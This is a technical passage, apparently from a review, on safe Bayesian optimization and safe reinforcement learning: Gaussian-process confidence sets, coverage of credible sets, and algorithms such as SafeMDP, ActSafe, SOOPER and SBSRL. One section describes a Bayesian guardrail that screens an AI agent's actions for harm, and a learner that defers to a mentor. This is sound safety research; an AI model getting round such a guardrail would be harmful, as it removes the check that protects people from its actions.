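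To make the set computable, Neiswanger and Ramdas restrict the functions indirectly, by replacing the prior in the ratio with one that has a slightly larger variance. The size of the increase reflects how much they trust the prior. An increase of zero gives the full guarantee with no restriction on the functions, while a very large one gives the ordinary posterior band. Their simulations use a 1% increase, a compromise they chose by judgement.

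One simulation shows why a user might accept wider bands. Neiswanger and Ramdas drew a function from a GP with length scale 1, then analysed it with a GP of length scale 3, under which functions are typically much smoother. The ordinary 95% band was already narrow and wrong after three measurements, and it stayed wrong. The ratio band was very wide at first and narrowed as data came in. In their optimization tests, a learner with the ordinary band failed to find the minimum under a wrong prior, and using the ratio band reduced the problem. Under the right prior both learners found the minimum, but the one with the ordinary band found it sooner. The ratio band still needs a correct noise model, and it began to fail when the true noise was twice as large as assumed.

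### Credible sets and coverage

A set that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible set. With few parameters and plenty of data, the distinction between credible sets and confidence sets hardly matters. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under mild conditions the data eventually outweigh the prior, and a 95% credible set then has about 95% coverage. The theorem does not apply to functions, because they have infinitely many parameters.

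Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, gives a simple example. The unknown is an infinite list of numbers b₁, b₂, …, such as the coefficients of a function. The data are one noisy reading of each number, with noise variance 1/n, where n acts as the sample size. The prior for bᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/i². The data outweigh the prior for bᵢ only if 1/n is less than 1/i², or equivalently if i is less than √n. With n = 10,000, this holds for the first 99 numbers. For all the others, the prior counts at least as much as the data. A larger sample moves this cutoff further along the list, but there are always infinitely many numbers beyond it.

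Freedman studies the total squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean. The Bayesian treats all of the uncertainty in this distance as random, but for a fixed truth part of it is bias, because the prior pulls each estimate towards zero. This bias rises and falls as the sample size n grows. For almost every truth drawn from the prior itself, the actual distance at some sample sizes is typically many posterior standard deviations larger than the Bayesian expects.

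The earlier result behind this example comes from *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression* (Cox, 1993), which studied smooth functions with a Gaussian prior. For almost every function drawn from the prior, the coverage of a 95% credible region falls below any positive number, however small, at infinitely many sample sizes. But Cox (1986), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, a report version of the same work, calculates that at any one large sample size, between 89% and 93% of the functions drawn from the prior have a coverage of at least 95%, depending on how smooth the prior is. The average coverage over all functions drawn from the prior is 95%.

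These theorems concern regions for the whole function and sample sizes that grow without limit, so they do not predict how often a cutoff will fail in a run of 20 trials. Cox suspected that intervals at single points fail in the same way but could not prove it. The theorems do show that more data will not automatically turn a credible set into a confidence set.

*Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) summarizes earlier work on priors of fixed smoothness. Credible sets usually have good coverage if the prior expects rougher functions than the true one, but if it expects smoother functions, they can be far too small and have a coverage of zero. An engineer could choose a rough prior to be safe, but this gives worse estimates, and nobody knows the true smoothness.

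The usual remedy is to estimate the smoothness from the data. Szabó and colleagues prove that the credible sets will then always miss some functions, which they call "inconvenient truths". At any noise level, the data determine only a limited number of a function's leading coefficients. If the last few of these happen to be zero, the function looks smoother than it is, and the method makes the set too narrow. A safe learner can make a similar mistake. If f changes slowly around the seed set and steeply further out, a length scale fitted to the data will be too long in the steep region, where it matters most.

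### A draw from the prior has infinite norm

The two kinds of guarantee make incompatible assumptions about f, even though they use the same kernel and the same formulas for μ and σ.

A draw from a GP has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ zᵢ eᵢ(x),

where the eᵢ are fixed functions, the aᵢ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero, and the zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The kernel determines the eᵢ and the aᵢ. For a function g(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ eᵢ(x), the squared RKHS norm is Σᵢ cᵢ²/aᵢ². For a draw from the GP, cᵢ = aᵢzᵢ, so the factors aᵢ cancel:

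‖f‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ².

The sum has infinitely many terms, each 1 on average, so it is infinite with probability one. A function with a finite norm has coefficients that shrink faster than the aᵢ, which makes it smoother than a typical draw. If the kernel has only finitely many terms, as a linear kernel does, the sum is finite and there is no conflict.

Under the GP prior, the functions that satisfy some norm bound have a total probability of zero. An engineer who believes in the prior must therefore believe that every norm bound is false. A statement with a posterior probability of 99% could also, in principle, fail for every function that satisfies a norm bound.

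A finite grid removes the contradiction but not the practical difference. On a grid of 1,000 points, the smallest norm of a function that matches a draw from the GP is typically about √1000 ≈ 32. With B = 32 in the running example, the lower bound at the seed would be below −2, so the band could not certify even the seed, which the engineer already knows is safe. A bound such as B = 2 restricts f to functions with much smaller norms than typical draws from the prior. The cutoff can use a small z only because it ignores the least likely functions.

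### The Bayesian reply

One argument for cutoffs is that B is hard to justify, whereas engineers can often check a GP prior against records from similar machines. Tokmak and colleagues add that existing methods for estimating a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant from data are either heuristics or give guarantees that average over a distribution of functions. Someone who uses these methods has already given up the worst-case guarantee, so the choice is often between stating a prior and relying on an unstated one.

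The defender can also question whether worst cases matter. The inconvenient truths of Szabó and colleagues are few in several senses and improbable under every prior the method considers. The machine with the unsafe trial at 0.39 is possible in theory, but an engineer who has seen hundreds of similar machines may have good reason to think it rare. A manufacturer that tunes a thousand machines cares about the fraction that break, and an average over the prior describes that fraction.

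This reply is strong when the prior describes a real population. A single prototype has no such population, so the 99% is only as reliable as the engineer's judgement. Freedman warns that Bayesians in infinite dimensions need to be convinced of the "fine details of their priors", because coverage depends on them. Records rarely settle such details. They may establish a typical length scale, but they provide little evidence of how often a function drops suddenly, and safety depends on those drops. A norm bound is no easier to verify, but it does not require the engineer to say how probable each function is.

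### Planning for the worst plausible model

Some proposals combine the two ideas by using the posterior to decide which hypotheses to take seriously, then acting on the worst of those. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized learner that acts in an unknown environment and can ask a mentor to choose an action for it. The learner ranks a countable list of models of the environment by posterior probability and takes models from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold q. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It defers to the mentor at random times, more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always when every plan has a worst-case expected reward of zero.

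Their safety theorem concerns any event that has not happened before, including a catastrophe that the designers never thought of. The chance that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − q) / (c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model. The number c belongs to a second model, which agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its prior probability is c·w. Until the event happens, both models fit the data equally well, so the posterior probability of the second is always c times that of the first. By the martingale argument behind the ratio set, the true model rarely loses much of its probability, so the second model rarely does either. If its posterior probability is above 1 − q, a set that covers more than q of the total cannot leave it out. The learner then expects nothing from any plan that causes the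 event, and either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

With w = 0.001, c = 0.1 and a permitted risk of 1%, the formula requires q to be 0.999999, far stricter than an ordinary 99%. In the second of the two cases above, where the truth has a probability of 0.002, a set that covers 99% of the posterior could well omit the truth, but a set that covers 99.9999% could not. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control can raise w, since the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior.

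Cohen and Hutter prove that a learner with this kind of pessimism still does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and that the probability of it asking the mentor goes to zero. In their example, a mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the learner comes to pick heads more than half the time. But the learner has to plan under every model in a huge set, which they describe as intractable except for very simple classes of models.

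Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set to check the actions of an AI system. A guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a limit C. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. The highest prediction of harm on the committee is always at least as high as the right expert's, while the average can be wrong if the right expert is in the minority. To exclude improbable hypotheses, the guardrail ranks them all by posterior probability and keeps one only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.

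If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the truth, the truth stays in the set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because, by the ratio bound, the posterior probability of the truth stays above δ times its prior probability with that probability, and so above α, while the total it is compared with is at most 1. A weakness is that choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior probability of the truth, which nobody has identified. The ratio set needs no such limit because it compares each hypothesis's posterior probability with its own prior probability.

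Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The rewards depend on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, and a reward above a threshold sets off an explosion that ends the game. Each game lasts at most 25 rounds, and they ran 10,000 games per setting. The posterior cutoff guardrail averaged the probability of an explosion over all patterns. It prevented all explosions with a strict limit C, but explosions were frequent with a looser one. When C was 0.1, explosions were common even with a guardrail that was given the true pattern, because the risk accumulates over the rounds. If every action carried a 10% risk, a 25-round game would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

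With α close to 0, the cautious set rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the posterior cutoff. The theorem requires a small α, below about 0.00001 for 1,024 equally likely patterns and δ = 0.01. The test also favoured the posterior cutoff, because the hidden pattern was drawn from the same prior that the guardrails used. It therefore shows how much reward caution gives up when the prior is right, but not how much caution helps when the prior is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the unsolved problems, since however much data there is, some simple hypothesis may fit it and still predict harm from harmless actions.

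### Sampling functions instead of using a formula

When the prior is not a GP, the posterior may have no closed form. The method of Tokmak and colleagues doesn't need one, because it takes the lowest of many sampled functions as its lower bound. Their model is a sum of fixed basis functions with random coefficients, which may have heavy tails. For each sample, the method draws a set of coefficients and an error for each measurement, then changes the coefficients by the smallest amount that makes the function pass through the measurements minus the errors.

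A theorem about optimization with random constraints gives the number of samples needed. In an example with 1,000 grid points, keeping f within the sampled range with probability 90% takes 21,338 sampled functions, with a chance of at most 0.1% that the samples are unrepresentative. Only 41 of these functions were the highest or lowest at any grid point, so the rest didn't affect the bounds. A refined theorem uses this count to reduce the requirement to 674 samples. Fewer samples also give narrower bounds over most of the grid, so the learner can certify more trials.

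The 90% has a weaker basis than in a standard Bayesian analysis. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled functions generally do not follow the posterior from Bayes' rule. They instead assume that, given the data, f has the same distribution as the samples. But a prior and a noise distribution already determine the posterior. Where that posterior differs from the samples' distribution, the 90% no longer follows from the prior, and the engineer has to defend the sampling procedure itself.

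Their hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a rod hinged to its end. The learner tuned two of the controller's four gains on a grid of 10,201 settings. In each trial, the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its starting direction and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. The learner started from one safe setting and completed its 20 trials without a violation. By then, the rod swung noticeably less than it had under the first controller.

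The run shows that the method can make useful progress on a real machine, but it is weak evidence about the failure rate. If every trial had carried an independent 10% risk of a violation, which is roughly the theorem's limit for each round, a run of 20 trials would still have had a 12% chance of ending without one.

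## Safe reinforcement learning: confidence sets over how the world responds

A robot is usually unchanged after testing a safe controller setting, so the learner can choose its next trial freely. A rover that has driven into a crater no longer has that freedom. Reinforcement learning deals with such systems. The learner acts over many steps, and each action changes the state in which it has to choose the next one. A policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The state develops as

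xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ) + wₜ,

where xₜ is the state, aₜ the action and wₜ random noise. The unknown function f no longer measures how safe a trial is. It now describes the dynamics, meaning how the state responds to an action.

An action can do no harm at the time and still make harm unavoidable later. A car approaching a wall at 10 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 4 metres per second every second. If it is still at full speed 12 metres from the wall, nothing has gone wrong yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. A learner that knows only that the brakes can slow the car by somewhere between 4 and 6 metres per second every second has to start braking at 12.5 metres to be sure of stopping, although 8.3 metres would be enough if the true value were 6.

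### One policy for every dynamics function

The confidence sets from GP regression also apply to a system's dynamics. The learner models each state variable's response with its own GP, which takes the state and the action as inputs. Learning proceeds in episodes of T steps, and someone resets the system to its starting state after each one. After n episodes, the confidence set Fₙ contains all dynamics functions that stay within βσ of the mean in every variable.

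Let c(x, a) be the cost of taking action a in state x, and let J(π, f) be the expected total cost of an episode under policy π and dynamics f. The robust constraint is

max J(π, f) ≤ d, with the maximum over all f in Fₙ,

where d is the cost budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true dynamics f\* in every episode, and then every policy that the learner runs stays within the budget on the real system. This is the unanimity argument again, applied to policies instead of trials.

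The learner has to choose the policy before it knows which function is true. Suppose a boat reaches a fork where the left channel is blocked, and the learner doesn't know whether the steering is reversed. Under either function, one way of turning the wheel leads to the open channel, but no way of turning it is safe under both. The learner should have found out how the boat steers earlier, where a wrong turn would have done no harm.

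### Safe at every step, or within budget on average

A bound on expected total cost is weaker than a guarantee that the system never enters an unsafe state. Suppose a crash has cost 1 and ends the episode, everything else has cost 0, and the budget is d = 0.01. A policy that crashes in one of every 100 episodes on average then satisfies the constraint. The 1 − δ guarantee covers errors about the dynamics for the whole run, but the crash risk that the budget permits still accumulates over episodes, even if the confidence set always contains the true dynamics.

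If the noise is normally distributed, every action has some chance of ending in an unsafe state, so no policy can meet a budget of zero. Methods that guarantee safety at every step therefore usually assume that the dynamics have no noise or bounded noise.

### States the learner can leave again

The first full exploration result of this kind is for a simpler problem in which the dynamics are known. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider a system with finitely many states, where each action leads to a known next state. The unknown is a safety value for each state, which must be at or above the threshold h. A GP models this value, as in SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state passes three tests:

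- It is safe: the lower bound at a state already in the set, together with the Lipschitz constant, puts it at or above h.
- It is reachable: one action leads to it from the set.
- It is returnable: a path through certified states leads from it back to the set.

The algorithm finds the returnable states by working backwards. It starts with the current set, adds every certified state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The learner then follows the shortest certified path to the most uncertain state that might expand the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the way is safe, and the learner eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy ε.

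The test used Mars terrain data covering 120 by 70 metres at a resolution of one metre. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold limited it to 25, or a rise of 0.47 metres per one-metre step. It was allowed to drive down steep slopes, so it could easily enter a crater in one corner but could not get back out. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements without entering the crater. A version without the return test soon got stuck. A version without the safety threshold crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe step, as did a rover that moved at random. Another version, which ignored whether a measurement could expand the set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

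These comparisons show that both tests are necessary. But the comparisons provide little evidence about the 1 − δ guarantee, because Turchetta and colleagues replaced the theorem's β with a constant that amounts to 1.4 standard deviations. They chose this constant to make each measurement, rather than the whole run, safe with high probability. They also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and useful exploration.

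### Regions that the system never leaves

In a continuous system with unknown dynamics, the learner cannot list its return paths. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a Lyapunov function v(x), which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright, and positive everywhere else. If v falls at every step from every state in the region v(x) ≤ c, except the target itself, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it and settles at the target. The target's region of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

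When the dynamics are unknown, v has to fall for every next state that the band allows:

v(μ(x, π(x))) + Lᵥ·βσ(x, π(x)) < v(x),

where Lᵥ is the Lipschitz constant of v. Suppose v(x) = |x|, the model predicts that the next state is 0.8x, and the band extends 0.1x² to each side. The condition 0.8|x| + 0.1x² < |x| then holds up to |x| = 2. If more data halve the width of the band, the region grows to |x| = 4.

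Because the condition holds at every state in the region, the learner only has to predict one step ahead. In simulation, the method improved a neural network policy for an inverted pendulum without ever letting the pendulum fall. However, the learner must check the whole region on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and a car with seven needs 10¹⁴. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method also relies on someone resetting the system by hand at every step.

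### Plans that end somewhere safe

Predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) adds the requirement that each plan end in a region, given at the start, where a known controller keeps the system safe. For each step of a plan, the learner computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could reach at that step under any function in the confidence set. It accepts the plan only if all the ellipsoids avoid unsafe states and the last one lies inside the safe region.

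If the learner finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it continues with the old one, which leads to the safe region, where the known controller takes over. A safe action is therefore always available. This extends SafeMDP's return test to unknown dynamics. Koller and colleagues used the method to explore a simulated inverted pendulum. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of method as safe during learning but points out that it does not guarantee finding a good policy and takes a lot of computation in real time.

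### Exploring when no action qualifies

In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) do not require an initial safe region with a working controller, which may not exist. They assume a known barrier function b(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. An action is acceptable if b does not fall too fast, and the permitted rate shrinks as the boundary gets closer. The confidence set gives lower and upper bounds on the rate of change of b for each action. As long as some action's lower bound meets the condition with a margin, the learner takes the acceptable action closest to the one the task calls for.

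When no action qualifies, the learner takes the one with the highest upper bound, measures the response and updates the GP. In SafeOpt's setting, this optimism leads to unsafe trials. It is safe here because the system's speed has a known limit and the boundary is still some distance away. The functions in the set predict different responses to the action, but under all of them the system cannot reach the boundary in the next instant.

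The learner must therefore find an acceptable action before it uses up that distance. The theorem limits how many exploratory measurements this takes and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system never leaves the safe region. For two state variables with β = 6, an information gain of 10 each, a noise level of 0.1, and all other constants equal to 1, the limit is about 5,000 measurements. They would have to be no more than about 0.2 milliseconds apart. (The printed condition has its inequality the wrong way round and asks for a long interval, but the explanation below it correctly asks for frequent measurements.)

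Capone and colleagues kept a simulated cruise control system and a simulated quadcopter safe without any initial data. The demanding assumption is that the engineer knows a barrier function that works for the system, even though its dynamics are unknown.

### How errors grow along a trajectory

Methods that predict many steps ahead have to deal with errors that build up. Let the model's error in a single step be at most e, and suppose that the true system, run with a fixed policy, multiplies the distance between two states by at most L in each step. The prediction then starts each step with the error so far, stretches it by up to L and adds up to e. After t steps the error is at most

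e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

For e = 0.01 and L = 1.2, this comes to 0.26 after 10 steps and 455 after 50. With L = 1 it is 0.5 after 50 steps, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1. Long plans are therefore hard to certify for an unstable system, even if the model is accurate.

For expected costs, normal noise makes a better bound possible. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare the costs of one policy under two dynamics functions that differ by at most e in every state. If e is much smaller than the noise's standard deviation s, the two distributions of the next state overlap almost completely. Roughly speaking, the difference then has a chance of at most e/s per step of changing what happens, and any such change affects the total cost by at most T·C, where C is the highest cost of a single step. Adding this up over T steps gives

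|J(π, f) − J(π, f′)| ≤ T²·C·e/s.

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, not exponentially. But for T = 50, C = 1, s = 0.1 and e = 0.01, it is 250, which exceeds the maximum possible episode cost of 50. Reducing the bound to 5 requires e = 0.0002. Vignola and colleagues note that the growth becomes exponential again for more general noise.

### Why nobody computes the exact worst case

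For a single trial, the worst function in the set was easy to find, because its value at that trial is the lower edge of the band. A trajectory is harder because it passes through many states, and the function itself affects which ones. With a few discrete states, the learner can work backwards from the last step and pick the worst permitted next state each time. With continuous states, it needs the worst-case cost from every point in a high-dimensional space, and it has to repeat the calculation for every policy it considers.

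The band also contains functions that the ellipsoid behind it excludes, such as one that rises from the lower edge to the upper edge between two nearby points. This didn't matter for single trials, but a trajectory can pass through both points, and a constraint over the whole band then guards against a function the norm bound has already ruled out. ActSafe and the two later methods below use the band to define their sets.

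### ActSafe: a safe set of policies

ActSafe transfers SafeOpt's idea from trials to policies. It starts from a seed set of safe policies. A new policy π enters the safe set if some policy π′ in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where P(π′) is the worst-case cost of π′ over the confidence set, and D limits how much the cost can change when the learner acts according to π instead. In its first phase, the learner ignores the reward and runs the safe policy whose trajectory passes through the most uncertain states. This narrows the band and expands the safe set. In the second phase, it looks for the highest reward within the safe set.

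The theorem of As and colleagues guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every policy stays within the budget. It also bounds the length of the first phase, but the bound contains a factor of T⁶, which is about 16 billion for episodes of 50 steps. The exact algorithm is hard to run in continuous spaces, so the practical version replaces the worst-case cost with an approximation that penalizes model uncertainty.

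With GP models of a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole (a cart that balances a pole), ActSafe incurred no costs in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the mean dynamics incurred costs but ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, the method trains a group of neural networks, called an ensemble, to predict the same thing and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. An untrained ensemble cannot predict danger, so the learner first collected data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. After that, it violated the constraints much less than the competing methods, but still violated them sometimes. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but a real robot would be most likely to break during it.

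### Falling back on a policy that already works

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts from a single cautious policy, which an engineer might obtain from a simulator or from recorded data. This prior policy has to be safe under every function in the initial confidence set. The learner may try other actions as long as it can still afford to return to the prior policy. Before each action it checks that

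cost so far + ρᵗ·Q(xₜ, aₜ) < d,

where Q is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking this action and following the prior policy from then on. The discount factor ρ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. If the check fails, the prior policy takes over.

Q avoids the search for the worst function by using the mean dynamics and adding a multiple of σ to the cost of every step. The theorem gives a multiple that is large enough. With ρ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 6, noise of 0.1, and costs and kernel variance of at most 1, it is about 18,000, so a single step with σ = 0.001 would raise the estimate by 18. When Wendl and colleagues tested several multiples on the cart-pole, higher ones kept the costs within the budget more reliably but gave less reward.

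The learner trains on trajectories simulated with its own model. A simulated trajectory ends where the check would fail, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid handing over to that policy whenever it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain states makes it explore while it pursues the reward, so it doesn't need a separate exploration phase first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and the total shortfall in reward over N episodes grows at most like γ^(7/2)·√N, where γ is the maximum information gain. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, this bound grows faster than N, so it gives no guarantee about the reward.

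The experiments used neural ensembles, which have not been proven to be calibrated. On five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout. In another test, a simulated robot had to reach a smaller target than the one the prior policy had trained on. A fallback that only braked also kept the robot safe, but learning was slower, and learners that started from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. A good prior policy therefore helps the learner find the reward as well as avoid harm. On a real race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five runs, and the average cost stayed within the budget.

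### Checking a policy against sampled dynamics

Vignola and colleagues replace the search for the worst function with a finite number of checks. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M dynamics functions f¹, …, f^M from the GP prior before learning starts. In each episode, it clips any part of a sampled function that lies outside the current band back to the band's edge. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward under the mean dynamics that satisfies

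J(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every m from 1 to M.

No finite sample can cover an infinite set, but it doesn't have to. It only has to include one function close to the truth. If some fᵐ is within ζ of f\* in every state variable and everywhere, the bound on error growth limits the difference between their expected costs to

Δ = ζ·√k·T²·C/s,

where k is the number of state variables. The learner doesn't know which function is the close one, but its policy satisfies the constraint for all of them. Therefore

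J(π, f\*) ≤ J(π, fᵐ) + Δ ≤ d.

This can fail in two ways, each with probability at most δ. Either no sampled function is close enough to f\*, or the band misses f\* and clipping moves the close function away from f\*. So with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in all episodes. The guarantee does not limit the cost of any single trajectory. It requires a starting policy that stays within the budget by a margin larger than Δ under every function in the initial band.

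The argument avoids the conflict between GP draws and norm bounds by using the GP only to supply candidate functions. The true function has a bounded norm, so it is not a typical draw, but draws come arbitrarily close to it with positive probability. Scenario methods such as that of Tokmak and colleagues instead give a probability that is valid if the true function is drawn from the sampling distribution.

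To make the learner explore, SBSRL requires the policy's trajectory to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, and otherwise lets it pursue the reward. Once no safe policy meets this requirement, the learner stops exploring and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward. This policy is nearly as good as the best one the learner could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies, provided γ³ grows more slowly than the number of steps. For a Matérn kernel, this requires ν to be larger than the number of inputs. Even a pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), so ν = 2.5 is not enough. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this condition.

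### How many samples are enough

The required number depends on the small-ball probability, the chance that a draw from a GP with mean zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. Vignola and colleagues write it as exp(−φ(ζ)). If the truth differs from the prior mean by a function of norm at most B, a draw is close to it with a probability of at least exp(−B²/2) times the small-ball probability. All k state variables have to be close at once, so the chance for one sampled dynamics function is at least

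p = exp(−k(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

All M samples miss with a probability of at most (1 − p)^M. This is no more than δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

Vignola and colleagues say that this number can be large but don't calculate it for their tasks. With k = 2, B = 2, δ = 0.01 and the earlier values T = 50, C = 1 and s = 0.1, ζ has to be about 0.00014 to keep Δ at 5, a tenth of the highest possible cost. For a kernel with variance 1, the chance that a draw is that close to zero at just one point is about 0.00011. The formula would give about 20 billion samples even if a draw had to be that close at only one point, and closeness everywhere is far less likely.

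The experiments used 30, the same number as ActSafe, to keep the amount of computation comparable. In this example, 30 would be too few even if ζ were so large that every draw from a zero-mean GP counted as close, because the factor exp(−B²/2) alone raises the required number to about 250.

So few samples may still be enough because the theorem's conditions are stricter than safety requires. A policy is safe if at least one sampled function gives it a cost at least as high as its real cost, even if that function is otherwise very different from the true one. For a policy chosen in advance, if the true function were drawn from the same distribution as the samples, the chance that the policy's real cost exceeded all 30 sampled costs would be at most 1 in 31, or about 3%. But this Bayesian bound doesn't account for the learner choosing its policy by testing it against those same 30 functions,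 which raises the real risk.

### Results with Gaussian processes

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up the pole of a cart-pole. In five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the mean dynamics violated the constraint in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than two versions of ActSafe that spent the first three or five episodes only exploring.

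These main tests did not use the sampling method from the theorem. At each step of a simulated trajectory, they drew a new random response from the GP, so no single function stayed in force from start to finish. This can understate the risk. If the model is wrong by 0.01 in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the errors can add up to 1, while independent errors of that size typically add up to only 0.1. A separate comparison, also with five runs each, found little difference on these tasks:

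| How SBSRL sampled the dynamics | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Largest cart-pole violation (average over runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from the prior, clipped (as in the theorem) | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| New functions from the posterior in each episode, clipped | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.025 |
| New draw at every step (main tests) | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

The planner also treated the constraints as penalties of fixed size, so a large enough reward could in principle outweigh a violation.

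### Five neural networks in place of the GP

The computing time for GP regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so for larger problems Vignola and colleagues use five neural networks as the sampled dynamics functions. Another network, the cost critic, estimates the policy's total cost under each of the five, and the learner tries to keep all five estimates within the budget.

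They state that the GP theorems do not apply to this version, which has only a conditional guarantee. If one of the five networks is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, the noise is normal, and the policy satisfies the tightened constraint under that network, then its expected cost on the real system is within the budget. No result gives the probability that these conditions hold. The small-ball bound applies to draws from a GP, and the trained networks are not such draws. The five networks learn from the same data and can make the same mistake, especially in states that the data do not cover. The critic's estimates may also be wrong.

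Vignola and colleagues tested the ensemble on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. They trained five starting models on recorded data and ran the learner five times from each. SBSRL stayed within the budget throughout and earned more reward than SOOPER. An ordinary learner with no added caution exceeded the budget on some tasks. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay within the budget. Adding more networks increased the safety margin and slightly lowered the reward.

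The hardware trial used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times per second. The model's 45 inputs included recent measurements and actions as well as current ones, to compensate for delays in the motors and camera system. The learner started with 25,000 recorded steps, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but mediocre policy. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact.

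Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, SBSRL earned more reward than the starting policy and kept the average cost within the budget. A version that used only the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training. Both versions started from the same recorded data and trained networks, so the difference is evidence that checking each network separately helps. But the published curves average over the three runs, so they do not rule out a hard collision with the tyres in a single episode.

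## When the set misses the true function

Every safety argument so far assumes that the confidence set contains f. The formula for β makes this likely only if the engineer supplies the correct kernel and length scale, norm bound B and noise level R. Some of these inputs are much easier to know in advance than others.

The noise level is the easiest to check, because an engineer can repeat a seed trial many times without risk and measure the spread of the readings. However, an error that occurs once in 1,000 trials has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50 repetitions. The noise may also be larger at other settings than at the seed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* points out that this often happens when engineers tune real machines, and that network delays and radar or lidar readings can have heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian condition allows.

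The choice of kernel family is usually harmless, because functions in the RKHS of a common kernel can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The length scale matters much more. Under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, the bump exp(−x²/2w²) has norm 1 at width w = 1 and norm 1.26 at w = 0.75. At w = 0.7 its norm is infinite, so no value of B is high enough. Yet the bumps with w = 0.75 and w = 0.7 never differ by more than about 0.05, which is half the largest noise in the running example. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, users refit the length scale as data come in, but Fiedler and colleagues note that guarantees for this practice are only slowly emerging.

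### Why nobody can read off B

For a kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′, the squared norm can be interpreted as an energy. It divides the function's power at each frequency by the kernel's power at that frequency, then adds up the results. Smooth kernels have almost no power at high frequencies, so fine ripples greatly increase the norm. With the squared exponential kernel and length scale 1, a ripple with a wavelength of 1.26 counts about 270,000 times as much as an equally large component that hardly varies. To derive B this way, an engineer would have to know the faint high-frequency content of a function that nobody has measured.

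The norm also depends on the kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list the norms of some simple functions under three Matérn kernels. The wave sin(2πx), for x between −1 and 1, has a height of 1, but its norm is 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21 under the next and 65 under the smoothest.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the other known formulas for the norm and found them no more usable. They suggest that the problem has attracted little attention because most other kernel methods only need the norm to be finite.

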